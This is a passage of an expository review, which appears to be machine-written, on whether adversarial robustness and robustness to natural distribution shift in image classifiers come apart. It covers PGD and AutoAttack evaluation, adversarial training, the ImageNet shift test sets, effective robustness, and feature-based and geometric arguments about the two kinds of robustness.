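# Adversarial robustness and robustness to natural distribution shift: the evidence that they come apart

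## What is being compared, and how each kind of robustness is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Engineers usually judge it by its accuracy on a test set of pictures that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. In this field the source is most often ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes with a validation set of 50,000 images. High accuracy on such a test set does not show how well the classifier handles pictures unlike its training data, which researchers have studied in two ways.

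Adversarial robustness is a classifier's accuracy on inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, after searching for the most damaging change. Robustness to natural distribution shift is its accuracy on real, unedited data collected in a different way, or from a different kind of source, than the training data. Text classifiers face both problems too. In each case, a model that did well on its test set does badly on inputs that a person would find no harder, so it was reasonable to hope that fixing one failure would also help with the other, but whether it does depends on exactly what one measures.

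### Two failures

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They moved every number in a photograph up or down by 0.007, which is about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. GoogLeNet, a 2014 ImageNet classifier, labelled the image a panda before the change and a gibbon after it, though a viewer would notice no difference. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result.

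A natural failure can occur between neighbouring frames of a video. A classifier labels one frame correctly, but a moment later the object has moved a little and the light has changed a little, and the classifier mislabels the new frame even though nobody has altered the image. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses two collections of such clips, in which neighbouring frames look alike to people but produce inconsistent predictions.

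Both changes look small. The attacker chose one from an enormous number of possible changes because it fooled this particular network, whereas the camera recorded whatever happened next.

### The attack as a maximisation problem

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. The usual ImageNet crop of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call the image x and its correct class c. An adversarial example is another image z that lies within a distance ε of x, keeps every number between 0 and 1, and gets a label other than c from the classifier.

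The distance is normally an Lp norm. The L-infinity norm of a change is the largest amount by which any single number moves, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. The limit ε is the attacker's budget. An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets every colour value move by up to 4 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses this budget for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images in ten classes. Budgets of this size are meant to leave the true label unchanged. Croce and colleagues grant that resistance to such small changes is necessary for robustness but far from sufficient.

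An attacker cannot easily search for "a wrong label" directly, because the label stays constant over most small changes and then jumps. So the attacker maximises a smooth stand-in:

max L(g(z), c) over all z with ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε and every number in z between 0 and 1.

Here g(z) is the list of scores the network gives to the classes, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less weight to the correct class. L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to c.

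Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why a tiny budget can be enough. Such a model multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum changes by εmn, where n is the count of numbers and m is the average size of a weight. This change can be large even when ε is small, because n can be very large. For an ImageNet crop at 4/255, the sum changes by about 2,360m. If the direction of each move were random, the changes would mostly cancel out, and with weights of equal size the sum would typically shift by only about 6m. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. They used it to design an attack, the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels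 once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does the same thing in many small steps. (The name is slightly off, since the attacker climbs the loss.) In the L-infinity version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, it runs like this:

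1. Start at the original image or, better, at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input number. Its sign tells the attacker whether raising that number would raise the loss.
3. Move every number by a small fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project: put any number that has left the permitted range back at the edge of that range.
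5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, if possible from several starting points. The attack succeeds on this image if it reaches any point that the network mislabels.

Each update is x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L)), where Π is the projection. With a budget of 4, a colour value of 100 may end anywhere from 96 to 104; if an update moves it to 105, the projection returns it to 104. Taori and colleagues ran 100 updates with a budget of 2/255 and a step of about 1/33 of the budget, so the steps add up to about three times the budget.

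PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss within the budget, because the loss has many separate local maxima there. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at different points, but with very similar losses. From this, the researchers conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients.

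### Why AutoAttack became the usual standard

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. It can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because leaving the image unchanged is allowed. Nobody can compute it exactly for realistic networks; the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Attacks give only an upper bound, because a successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but an unsuccessful one may have missed a change that would cause an error. Formal certificates give a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues left them out of their leaderboard because these bounds are often far below the true value.

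This asymmetry harmed the field. Researchers tested defences with PGD or weaker attacks and reported high robust accuracy that later attacks greatly reduced. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. A step size that doesn't suit the model keeps the attack from reaching the maximum loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks toward zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and finite-precision arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant therefore leaves every decision unchanged but makes the gradient vanish, so PGD has nothing to follow. For one published CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero,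 and that dividing the scores by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

AutoAttack runs four attacks with all settings fixed in advance. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. They start with steps of twice the budget, and when progress stalls they halve the step size and restart from the best point so far. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss. The other maximizes a loss that divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and a rival by the spread among the top scores, so that rescaling the scores has no effect. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that makes the model predict another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 random changes per image. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

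Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models without random components. In 48 cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. In the remaining case, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack that needs far more computation. Combining different attacks helped. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the ensemble; its paper had reported 31.4%. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

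AutoAttack requires no tuning by the user, so nobody can weaken it by tuning it badly, and results from different laboratories are comparable. RobustBench adopted it as its standard evaluation for these reasons. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimal test, and RobustBench also records any lower accuracy found with an adaptive attack, which a researcher designs against a particular defence. The leaderboard excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because such features tend to defeat standard attacks without making the model much harder to fool.

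### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to make the average loss on the training data small. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack described on the previous pages, which finds the permitted change δ that most raises the loss for each image x with label y. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ to make this worst-case loss small. S is the set of permitted changes, for instance all changes within 4/255 in the L-infinity norm. In practice, a program runs a few steps of PGD against the current network for each batch of training images, updates the parameters on the altered images instead of the originals, and repeats with new attacks on the updated network. Every PGD step requires another forward and backward pass, so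 the method takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mix of clean images and one-step attacks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this cut their network's error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also tried training on random noise with the same size limit, which takes less computation, but the error was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because random changes seldom line up with the weights and so rarely produce hard cases to train on. Mądry and colleagues replaced the one-step attack with PGD and used the min-max formula to describe attack and defence together. Three years later, Croce and Hein tested defences from across the field and found that the most robust were all variations on this method.

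When adversarial training makes the inner maximum small for an image, no change in S will fool the network on that image. But the designer chooses S, and it contains only changes that leave every pixel value nearly the same. A second photograph of the same chair, taken from the other side of the room, differs from the first by much more than 4/255 in most of its pixels. That difference lies outside S, so the guarantee doesn't cover the second photograph. If adversarial training helps with it, it must do so indirectly, through the kind of features the network relies on.

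### The test sets

Taori and colleagues call a distribution shift natural if the test images are unmodified, and synthetic if the images were made by editing existing ones to test robustness. Added noise, simulated fog and adversarial perturbations are all synthetic. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 natural and synthetic conditions and released the code and data, so other researchers can add models to the comparison.

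The sets below recur throughout the literature. Their descriptions follow Taori and colleagues and a later benchmark, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023).

| Test set | What it contains | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | A re-creation of the ImageNet test set with new photographs, in three versions of 10,000 images each | Natural |
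| ObjectNet | 50,000 photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints; 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet | Natural |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs in 200 ImageNet classes, all of them images that one ResNet-50 network got wrong | Natural, filtered |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures | Natural |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 black-and-white sketches covering all 1,000 classes | Natural |
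| ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust | Runs of similar-looking video frames around 1,109 and 2,530 central frames, in 30 and 24 broad classes | Natural |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet images with 15 types of damage (noise, blur, weather, digital artefacts), each at five strengths | Synthetic |

Although the "A" in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", its images are unaltered photographs. The collectors downloaded a large number of labelled photographs, ran a ResNet-50 (a widely used network and the usual baseline in this research) on them, and kept the ones it misclassified. ImageNet-A therefore tests something quite different from PGD, which perturbs images.

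Each of the two video sets yields two measurements. The first is accuracy on the central, or anchor, frames alone, which shows how well a model handles images taken from video. This is a dataset shift, like the one to ObjectNet. For the second, the evaluator checks up to 20 neighbouring frames that people have marked as similar and counts the model wrong if it misclassifies any of them. Taori and colleagues call this a consistency shift. Of the natural shifts, it is the most similar to an adversarial attack because it also takes the worst case among near-identical images, but it considers only a few real frames rather than every point within a perturbation budget. The other natural sets measure average accuracy over images that no one chose with the tested model in mind.

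ImageNet-C is also an average-case test. The damage is often easy to see, and every model is tested on the same damaged images. The usual score is the mean corruption error. To compute it, researchers average a model's error rate over the five strengths of each type of damage, then divide by the error rate of AlexNet (an early deep network) on the same images. The score is the average of these ratios over the 15 types, and lower is better. Some researchers report plain average accuracy instead.

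Researchers do not all classify the test sets in the same way. Liu and colleagues classify ImageNet-Sketch as synthesised data and treat ImageNetV2 as coming from the same distribution as ImageNet. Both are natural shifts by Taori and colleagues' criterion, because their images are unedited. Models also score lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, which shows that something in the data did change.

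A fair test also needs correct labels and matching classes. For their main natural test sets, Taori and colleagues used only those whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would show no large drop in accuracy. ObjectNet has some doubtful labels, but a substantial drop remains after allowing for them. Where a test set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, they compared accuracy on it with accuracy on the ImageNet test images from the same classes.

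### Why raw accuracy misleads

Accuracy on a shifted test set is not enough to tell which of two models is more robust to the shift. Taori and colleagues give an example in which model A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate under the shift, but only because it started out much more accurate. It lost 14 points and A lost 5, so it would be odd to call B more robust.

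Ordinary accuracy is a serious confounder because it varies a great deal between models and correlates with accuracy under most shifts. Comparing drops in accuracy does not remove the problem, since the expected drop may itself depend on a model's ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore compare a model's accuracy under shift with what its ordinary accuracy would predict.

The expectation comes from standard models, which are networks trained on the usual ImageNet training set without any method meant to add robustness. The testbed has 78 of them. Each is a point on a plot of shifted accuracy against ordinary accuracy, and a line is fitted to the points. The trend is linear only after both accuracies are transformed by the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 90% to 95% is almost four times as large a step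 as going from 50% to 55%. That seems right, since the first step halves the errors and the second removes a tenth of them. Converting the line back to ordinary percentages gives a function β(x), the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is x.

Write acc₁(f) for the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set and acc₂(f) for its accuracy on the shifted one. Effective robustness is

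ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A model on the line has ρ = 0, whatever its accuracy. In an invented example, the line has slope 1 on the logit scale and lies 0.6 below the line on which the shift leaves accuracy unchanged. Then β(80%) is 68.7% and β(90%) is 83.2%. Model A, with 80% standard accuracy and 75% under the shift, has ρ = +6.3 points. Model B, with 90% and 76%, has ρ = −7.2 points.

Effective robustness can still flatter a method. Suppose a standard network on the invented line scores 76% and 63.5%. Someone retrains it with a new robustness method, and it now scores 60% and 50%. A standard model with 60% would score only 45.2% under the shift, so ρ is +4.8 points. The retrained network is nevertheless worse on both test sets, and anyone who has to choose between the two should keep the old one. To catch such cases Taori and colleagues added relative robustness, which compares a model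 f′ with the same model f before the intervention:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

In the example τ is −13.5 points.

Relative robustness is not enough on its own either. If the new method had raised the network's accuracy from 76% to 80% on the ordinary test set and from 63.5% to 68.7% on the shifted one, τ would be +5.2 points and ρ would be zero. The gain is real, but any better classifier would have brought it, and a larger standard network might have been enough. A useful robustness method should therefore make both quantities positive. A positive ρ shows that the method did more than raise general accuracy, and a positive τ shows that it left the user better off under the shift. Both measures depend on the choice of shifted test set, and ρ also depends on which standard models are used to fit the line.

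### What it would mean for the two to come apart

Adversarial robustness and robustness to natural shift are separable if there are models that have either one without the other. A model has only adversarial robustness if it keeps a good share of its accuracy under a strong attack, such as AutoAttack, within a stated budget, but its ρ or τ on natural test sets is zero or negative. It has only natural robustness if its ρ and τ on natural test sets are positive, but an attack within a small budget removes most of its accuracy.

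Showing that adversarial and natural robustness are fully separate takes two kinds of model. A model that resists attack but does no better on new photographs shows that adversarial robustness is not sufficient for natural robustness. Adversarial robustness could still be necessary, so the case also needs a model that handles new photographs well but collapses under attack.

The claim that the two kinds of robustness can occur separately is also weaker than the claim that they conflict. Height and a good memory, for example, can occur separately without interfering with each other. A single model with both kinds of robustness would refute the claim that they exclude each other, but not the claim that they can occur separately. Whether they do may also depend on the shift. A model has a separate effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and the video frames, and adversarial training might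 well raise one of these and leave the others unchanged.

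## The view that both failures have one cause

The main reason to hope that one method could fix both failures is that classifiers may rely on patterns no person would use. Ordinary training lowers the loss with any pattern that predicts the label, including these. An attacker can deliberately alter such patterns, and they can also change when the data come from a new hospital or camera.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues state this view most broadly in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Networks that recognise cows on pasture can miss a cow on a beach, because grass predicted "cow" well in training. A pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had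 learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

They also built a toy example that shows why ordinary testing misses such rules. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could sort them by shape, size or position, and all three rules would score equally well on a test set built the same way. The network used position, and it did no better than guessing once the shapes appeared elsewhere.

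An adversarial attack fits the same scheme because it tests a model on unfamiliar data that are the worst possible for that particular model. Geirhos and colleagues interpret adversarial examples as "at least partly" a consequence of shortcuts.

### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made the claim precise enough to test. Take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

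E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted change for every image:

E[min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on clean images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, because only usefulness affects the loss. In adversarial training, relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the loss, so the network learns not to use it.

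The main experiment asks whether such features really carry information about clean photographs:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, pick a target class.
3. Perturb the image with PGD, within an L2 budget of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the label now looks simply wrong.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on the original, clean test images with their true labels.

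The new network reached 63.3% accuracy on the clean CIFAR-10 test set when the targets were chosen at random. Guessing would give 10%, and ordinary training gives 95.3%. The network reached 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and insects. Ilyas and colleagues then made the task harder by giving every image of a class the same wrong label, such as "deer" for all cats. A network that relied on visible shape would call clean cats deer and score close to zero, but the new network still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

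Only the perturbation tied these training images to their labels. What the network learned from them also worked on clean photographs, so the attack must have exploited patterns that do correlate with the classes. One objection is that the perturbations might also have carried a little visible information about the target class. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small leak of this kind in the version with random targets. Such a leak cannot explain the result in the version with fixed wrong labels, because the visible features there point to the wrong class.

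Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. They rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features an adversarially trained network used, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network classified 85.40% of clean images correctly, and 21.85% under an attack with budget 0.5. Under the same attack, a network trained in the ordinary way on the original images got none right, and an adversarially trained network got 70.90%. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data. The same account explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, suggests that people may miss these patterns because our eyes are not sharp enough or because we cannot take in patterns spread across a whole image.

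Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to have found the only cause. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that exploit no useful features.

The gap between this result and natural shift is larger. The clean test images came from the same source as the training images, so the experiment shows that non-robust features predict well on that source, but not that they stop predicting in a new environment. The shortcuts that most clearly fail in a new environment are often robust by the definition above. Changing each colour value by 4 steps out of 255 can't remove a meadow from a photograph, so adversarial training does little to stop a network from using grass to detect cows. Conversely, a faint texture that an attacker can easily reverse might be present in every photograph of a cat, whoever takes it. Both kinds of feature are called shortcuts, but a method that removes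 one kind can leave the other in place.

### Non-robust features on unedited photographs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, address part of this gap by looking for errors that non-robust features cause without an attacker. They ran an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one (L2 budget 1) on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Both networks were right on 66.14% of the images, and both were wrong on 19.57%. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.00%, and the adversarially trained one alone was right on 4.28%, or 2,140 images. Zhang and colleagues call these 2,140 images jammed because they believe non-robust features pull the ordinary network towards a wrong label.

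If so, removing the finest detail should help. After a filter removed it, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly. On the images that only the ordinary network had classified correctly, a stronger filter cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. When Zhang and colleagues added the misleading detail to other images, those images received the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. After a 2% crop at the edges, 738 of the jammed images were no longer jammed, but 873 others had become jammed.

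The ordinary network scores zero on the jammed images by definition, so any edit that changes some of its predictions can only raise its score. Two ordinary networks trained from different random starts would also disagree on some images, so non-robust features may not account for all of the 4.28%. Still, the filtering results fit the idea that the patterns an attacker exploits can also cause natural errors, which the one-cause view requires. On ImageNet, these patterns seem to help more often than they hurt, since the adversarially trained network lost 10.00% of the images and gained only 4.28%. The important question is whether that balance changes on a shifted test set, which can't be determined from the ImageNet validation images.

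### Why errors under noise imply errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, using geometry rather than a theory of features. They argue that we should expect adversarial examples given how often classifiers make mistakes on images with random noise.

Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, as it is for a linear model, and that it lies at Euclidean distance d from a clean image. Let w be the direction of length 1 that points from the image straight at the boundary. Now add noise η, an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ for each number in the image. Only the part of the noise along w brings the image closer to the boundary. That part, w · η, is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many numbers the image has. The classifier errs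 when w · η exceeds d, so its error rate under noise is

μ = P(w · η > d) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the boundary lies 2.33σ from the clean image. The squared length of the noise vector is a sum of n terms that average σ² each, so the vector's typical length is σ√n. For the usual ImageNet crop, n is 150,528 and the typical length is about 388σ. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy image is.

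With σ = 0.1, the noisy image is 38.8 away from the original, while the boundary is 0.23 away. If the model's weights are all the same size, an attacker can cover 0.23 by changing every colour value by 0.0006, or 0.15 of a brightness step. The gap between the two distances depends on the high dimension. With three numbers instead of 150,528, a typical noise vector would have length 0.17 and would not reach the boundary.

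Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how far they depart from this picture. For each test image they measured the noise level at which a network made 1% errors and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. In one ImageNet example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda at σ = 0.08 came out as "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest such error at 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. (An attack that was free to aim at any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the formula for one class can badly overstate how safe an image is.)

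They also used a theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, and no defence can push errors further from typical noisy images without also reducing the classifier's error rate under noise. The theorem applies to noisy images, but an attacker usually starts from a clean one. For clean images, the link is an empirical finding with exceptions. On MNIST, Ford and colleagues found an adversarially trained network that resisted small perturbations but did no better under noise.

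Ilyas and colleagues object that this argument does not explain where the errors under noise come from. Their own account could explain them, since noise should disturb non-robust features more than robust ones, so the two arguments are compatible. But Ford and colleagues' derivation applies more narrowly, because it relies on Gaussian noise spreading evenly in all directions around an image. A photograph from another camera angle is not a random step away from the original, and no similar formula turns an error rate on sketches into a distance. The link does not hold for every synthetic shift either, since the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did worse than an ordinary one under fog and reduced contrast.

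### Adversarial training as protection against nearby distributions

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, offer the most direct formal link between the two failures. They treat adversarial training as a case of distributionally robust optimisation, in which a model is trained for the worst data distribution in some set instead of for the training distribution P₀ alone:

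min over θ of max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ r of E_P[L(θ, x, y)].

W is a Wasserstein distance, here the smallest average of ‖x − x′‖² over all ways of moving images x to x′ that turn one distribution into the other without changing any labels. If an attacker moves every image by at most ε, this average is at most ε², so the set contains the attacked data when r = ε². The set also contains distributions that a limit on each image would rule out. For example, leaving 99% of the images alone and moving the other 1% by 10ε also gives an average of ε². A model with a low worst-case loss over the set therefore has a low average loss under the attack and under any natural shift that stays inside the set.

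This maximum is intractable for deep networks, so Sinha and colleagues replace the limit r with a penalty weight γ. For each training example, the attacker looks for the image z that maximises L(θ, z, y) − γ‖z − x‖². If the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, this function has a single peak that gradient ascent can find, and they can prove an upper bound on the worst-case loss for new data. But a large γ corresponds to a small set, so for large perturbations the method is only a heuristic, as they acknowledge.

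One of their experiments does show protection carrying over to a changed environment. They trained an agent to balance a pole on a simulated cart while perturbing its states, and then changed the physics. With a heavier pole, the agent lasted an average of 334.0 out of 400 steps, compared with 150.1 for an agent trained without perturbations. With stronger gravity, the averages were 398.5 and 189.8. This is encouraging, but a change in the physics shifts each successive state, which is close to what the agent had trained against.

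The guarantee may not help with photographs, because a rough calculation suggests that even mild natural shifts can move them too far. Ilyas and colleagues used an L2 budget of 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which corresponds to r = 9. That budget, spread evenly over a standard ImageNet crop, changes each colour value by about 2 brightness steps. Brightening the whole picture by 10 steps, which a viewer might not notice, moves it an L2 distance of 15. Neighbouring video frames are the most favourable natural case, but they are 19 apart if a moving edge changes 1% of the colour values by half the brightness range.

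Shifts between datasets involve even greater distances. If two photographs of the same class differ by a quarter of the brightness range in a typical colour value, they are 97 apart, a squared distance of about 9,400. With r = 9, the set allows for replacing roughly one photograph in a thousand. ObjectNet and collections of sketches change far more than that. If the classes occur in different proportions, the distance is infinite, because it doesn't allow labels to change. The guarantee covers slight sensor noise and other changes of that size. Nearly all the natural test sets lie outside it, so any help on them has to come through the features the network uses.

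### What the view predicts

If both failures have one cause, a model made more robust to either adversarial examples or natural shift should also become more robust to the other. An adversarially trained network no longer relies on many non-robust features, so it should show positive effective robustness on natural test sets. Its relative robustness should also be positive, unless the loss in ordinary accuracy cancels the gain. The benefit should be strongest on neighbouring video frames and weakest on ObjectNet or sketches.

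Ford and colleagues' formula predicts how much farther away the nearest errors should be after a network is trained to withstand noise. If training doubles the noise level at which the network has a 1% error rate, from σ = 0.1 to σ = 0.2, the distance to the nearest errors should grow from 0.23 to about 0.47.

The hardest test for the one-cause view is a model that handles natural shifts well without having been trained against attacks. If the view is right, the model does well because it relies less on shortcuts, which should leave an attacker less to exploit. It should therefore keep clearly more of its accuracy than a standard model does under attacks with a small budget. If its accuracy collapses just as a standard model's would, a defender of the view can reply that the model dropped shortcuts like grass but kept the faint patterns that attacks exploit. That may well be true, but it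 would mean that the two failures have separate causes and can be fixed separately.

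## The views that they are separate, that they conflict, or that it depends on the shift

An attacker limited to small changes can alter only the faint patterns in an image, whereas a new camera, place or artistic style can change most of the picture. Those who doubt the one-cause view start from this difference, but they disagree about whether it makes the two kinds of robustness independent, makes them conflict, or does one or the other depending on the shift.

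### Size and stability are different properties

The argument that the two kinds of robustness are separate distinguishes a feature's size relative to the attack budget from its stability, meaning how reliably it still predicts the label in a new setting. Size doesn't determine stability, since a large feature such as a meadow can be unstable and a faint texture can be stable.

In an invented example, two classifiers sort photographs into cows (+1) and camels (−1). One uses only coat texture and the other uses only the background, and each outputs the sign of its feature. Coat texture is +0.1 for every cow and −0.1 for every camel, in any country. The background is +3 for grass and −3 for sand, and its sign matches the animal's label in 95% of the training photographs but in only 50% of photographs from a new country. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2 (an L-infinity budget)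 in photographs from the original country.

The texture classifier is right on every photograph in both countries, but it is always wrong under attack because the attacker can turn +0.1 into −0.1. The background classifier is right on 95% of photographs in the home country and 50% in the other. The attacker can only reduce 3 to 2.8, which doesn't change the sign, so this classifier's accuracy in the home country stays at 95% under attack.

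A classifier that uses the animal's outline has both kinds of robustness, because the outline is as large as the background and as stable as the texture. A classifier that uses a faint artefact of the camera sensor has neither, because the artefact is small and unstable.

| Feature the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | After the shift | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat texture (size 0.1, stable) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
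| Background (size 3, unstable) | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Outline (size 3, stable) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sensor artefact (size 0.1, unstable) | 95% | 50% | 0% |

A network that relied mainly on features like the sensor artefact would fit the one-cause view, because dropping those features would help against both failures. The example proves only that a network can have one kind of robustness without the other. How often this happens depends on which features real networks use, and in photographs a feature's size and stability may well be correlated to some extent.

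In this example, adversarial training does harm only if the attack budget is large enough and the network has no large, stable feature to use. If texture and background are the only features available, ordinary training would make the network rely on texture, which is right 100% of the time, rather than background, which is right 95% of the time. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 would make it rely on background, because under attack background is still right 95% of the time and texture is never right. Accuracy in the new country would then fall from 100% to 50%. No combination of the two features would avoid this, because the attacker can always set the texture to zero, leaving only the background. With a budget of 0.05, the texture would survive the attack and the network would still rely on it. If the outline were also available, adversarial training would make the network rely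 on that large, stable feature instead.

### Adversarial training can favour large, unstable features

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found the same effect in a linear regression model. The model has to predict a number

Y = ⟨X, θ*⟩ + W

from a list of features X, which follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and W is independent Gaussian noise. The true weights θ* are non-zero only for the core features. The remaining features are spurious: they correlate with the core ones, but they add no information about Y to anyone who knows the core features. Without an attacker the best weights are θ* itself, so ordinary training on enough data gives the spurious features no weight.

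An attacker with budget ε in the Lp norm can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and always moves it further from Y. Moayeri and colleagues proved that the expected squared error under attack is

c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²,

where σ² is the ordinary mean squared error of the weights θ, c₁ = √(2/π), about 0.80, and c₂ = 1 − c₁². Training against the attacker therefore has to trade accuracy against small weights, and the attack norm determines what counts as small. Against an L1 attack, the penalty is the largest single weight. Against an L2 attack it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector, and against an L-infinity attack it is the sum of the absolute weights.

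Suppose, as an extreme case, that one core feature has a true weight of 1 and one spurious feature copies it exactly in the training data. Splitting the weight equally between the two leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the penalty from 1 to 0.71 against an L2 attack and to 0.5 against an L1 attack, so training against either attack shifts weight onto the spurious feature. Against an L-infinity attack the penalty stays at 1, so splitting the weight has no benefit. But if the spurious feature is three times as large as the core one, putting a weight of one third on it alone gives the same predictions and lowers the L-infinity penalty to 0.33, so the model stops using the core feature. If the spurious feature is smaller than the core one, L-infinity training puts no weight on it.

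The theorem only gives another formula for the loss. To see what follows in less extreme cases, Moayeri and colleagues minimised the formula numerically, with two core and three spurious features. Under L1 and L2 attacks, the share of squared weight on spurious features rose with the attack budget. Under L-infinity attacks, the share rose only after they scaled up the spurious features. They then broke the correlations by adding noise to the process that generates the spurious features. A model that could use all five features always lost more than one restricted to the core features.

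Their setting assumes unlimited training data and keeps core and spurious features in separate inputs, whereas in a photograph colour or texture may be mixed up with the object. Backgrounds come closest to meeting these assumptions, and most of their image tests concern them. They used 20 adversarially trained networks, with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 each trained against L2 and L-infinity attacks at five budgets.

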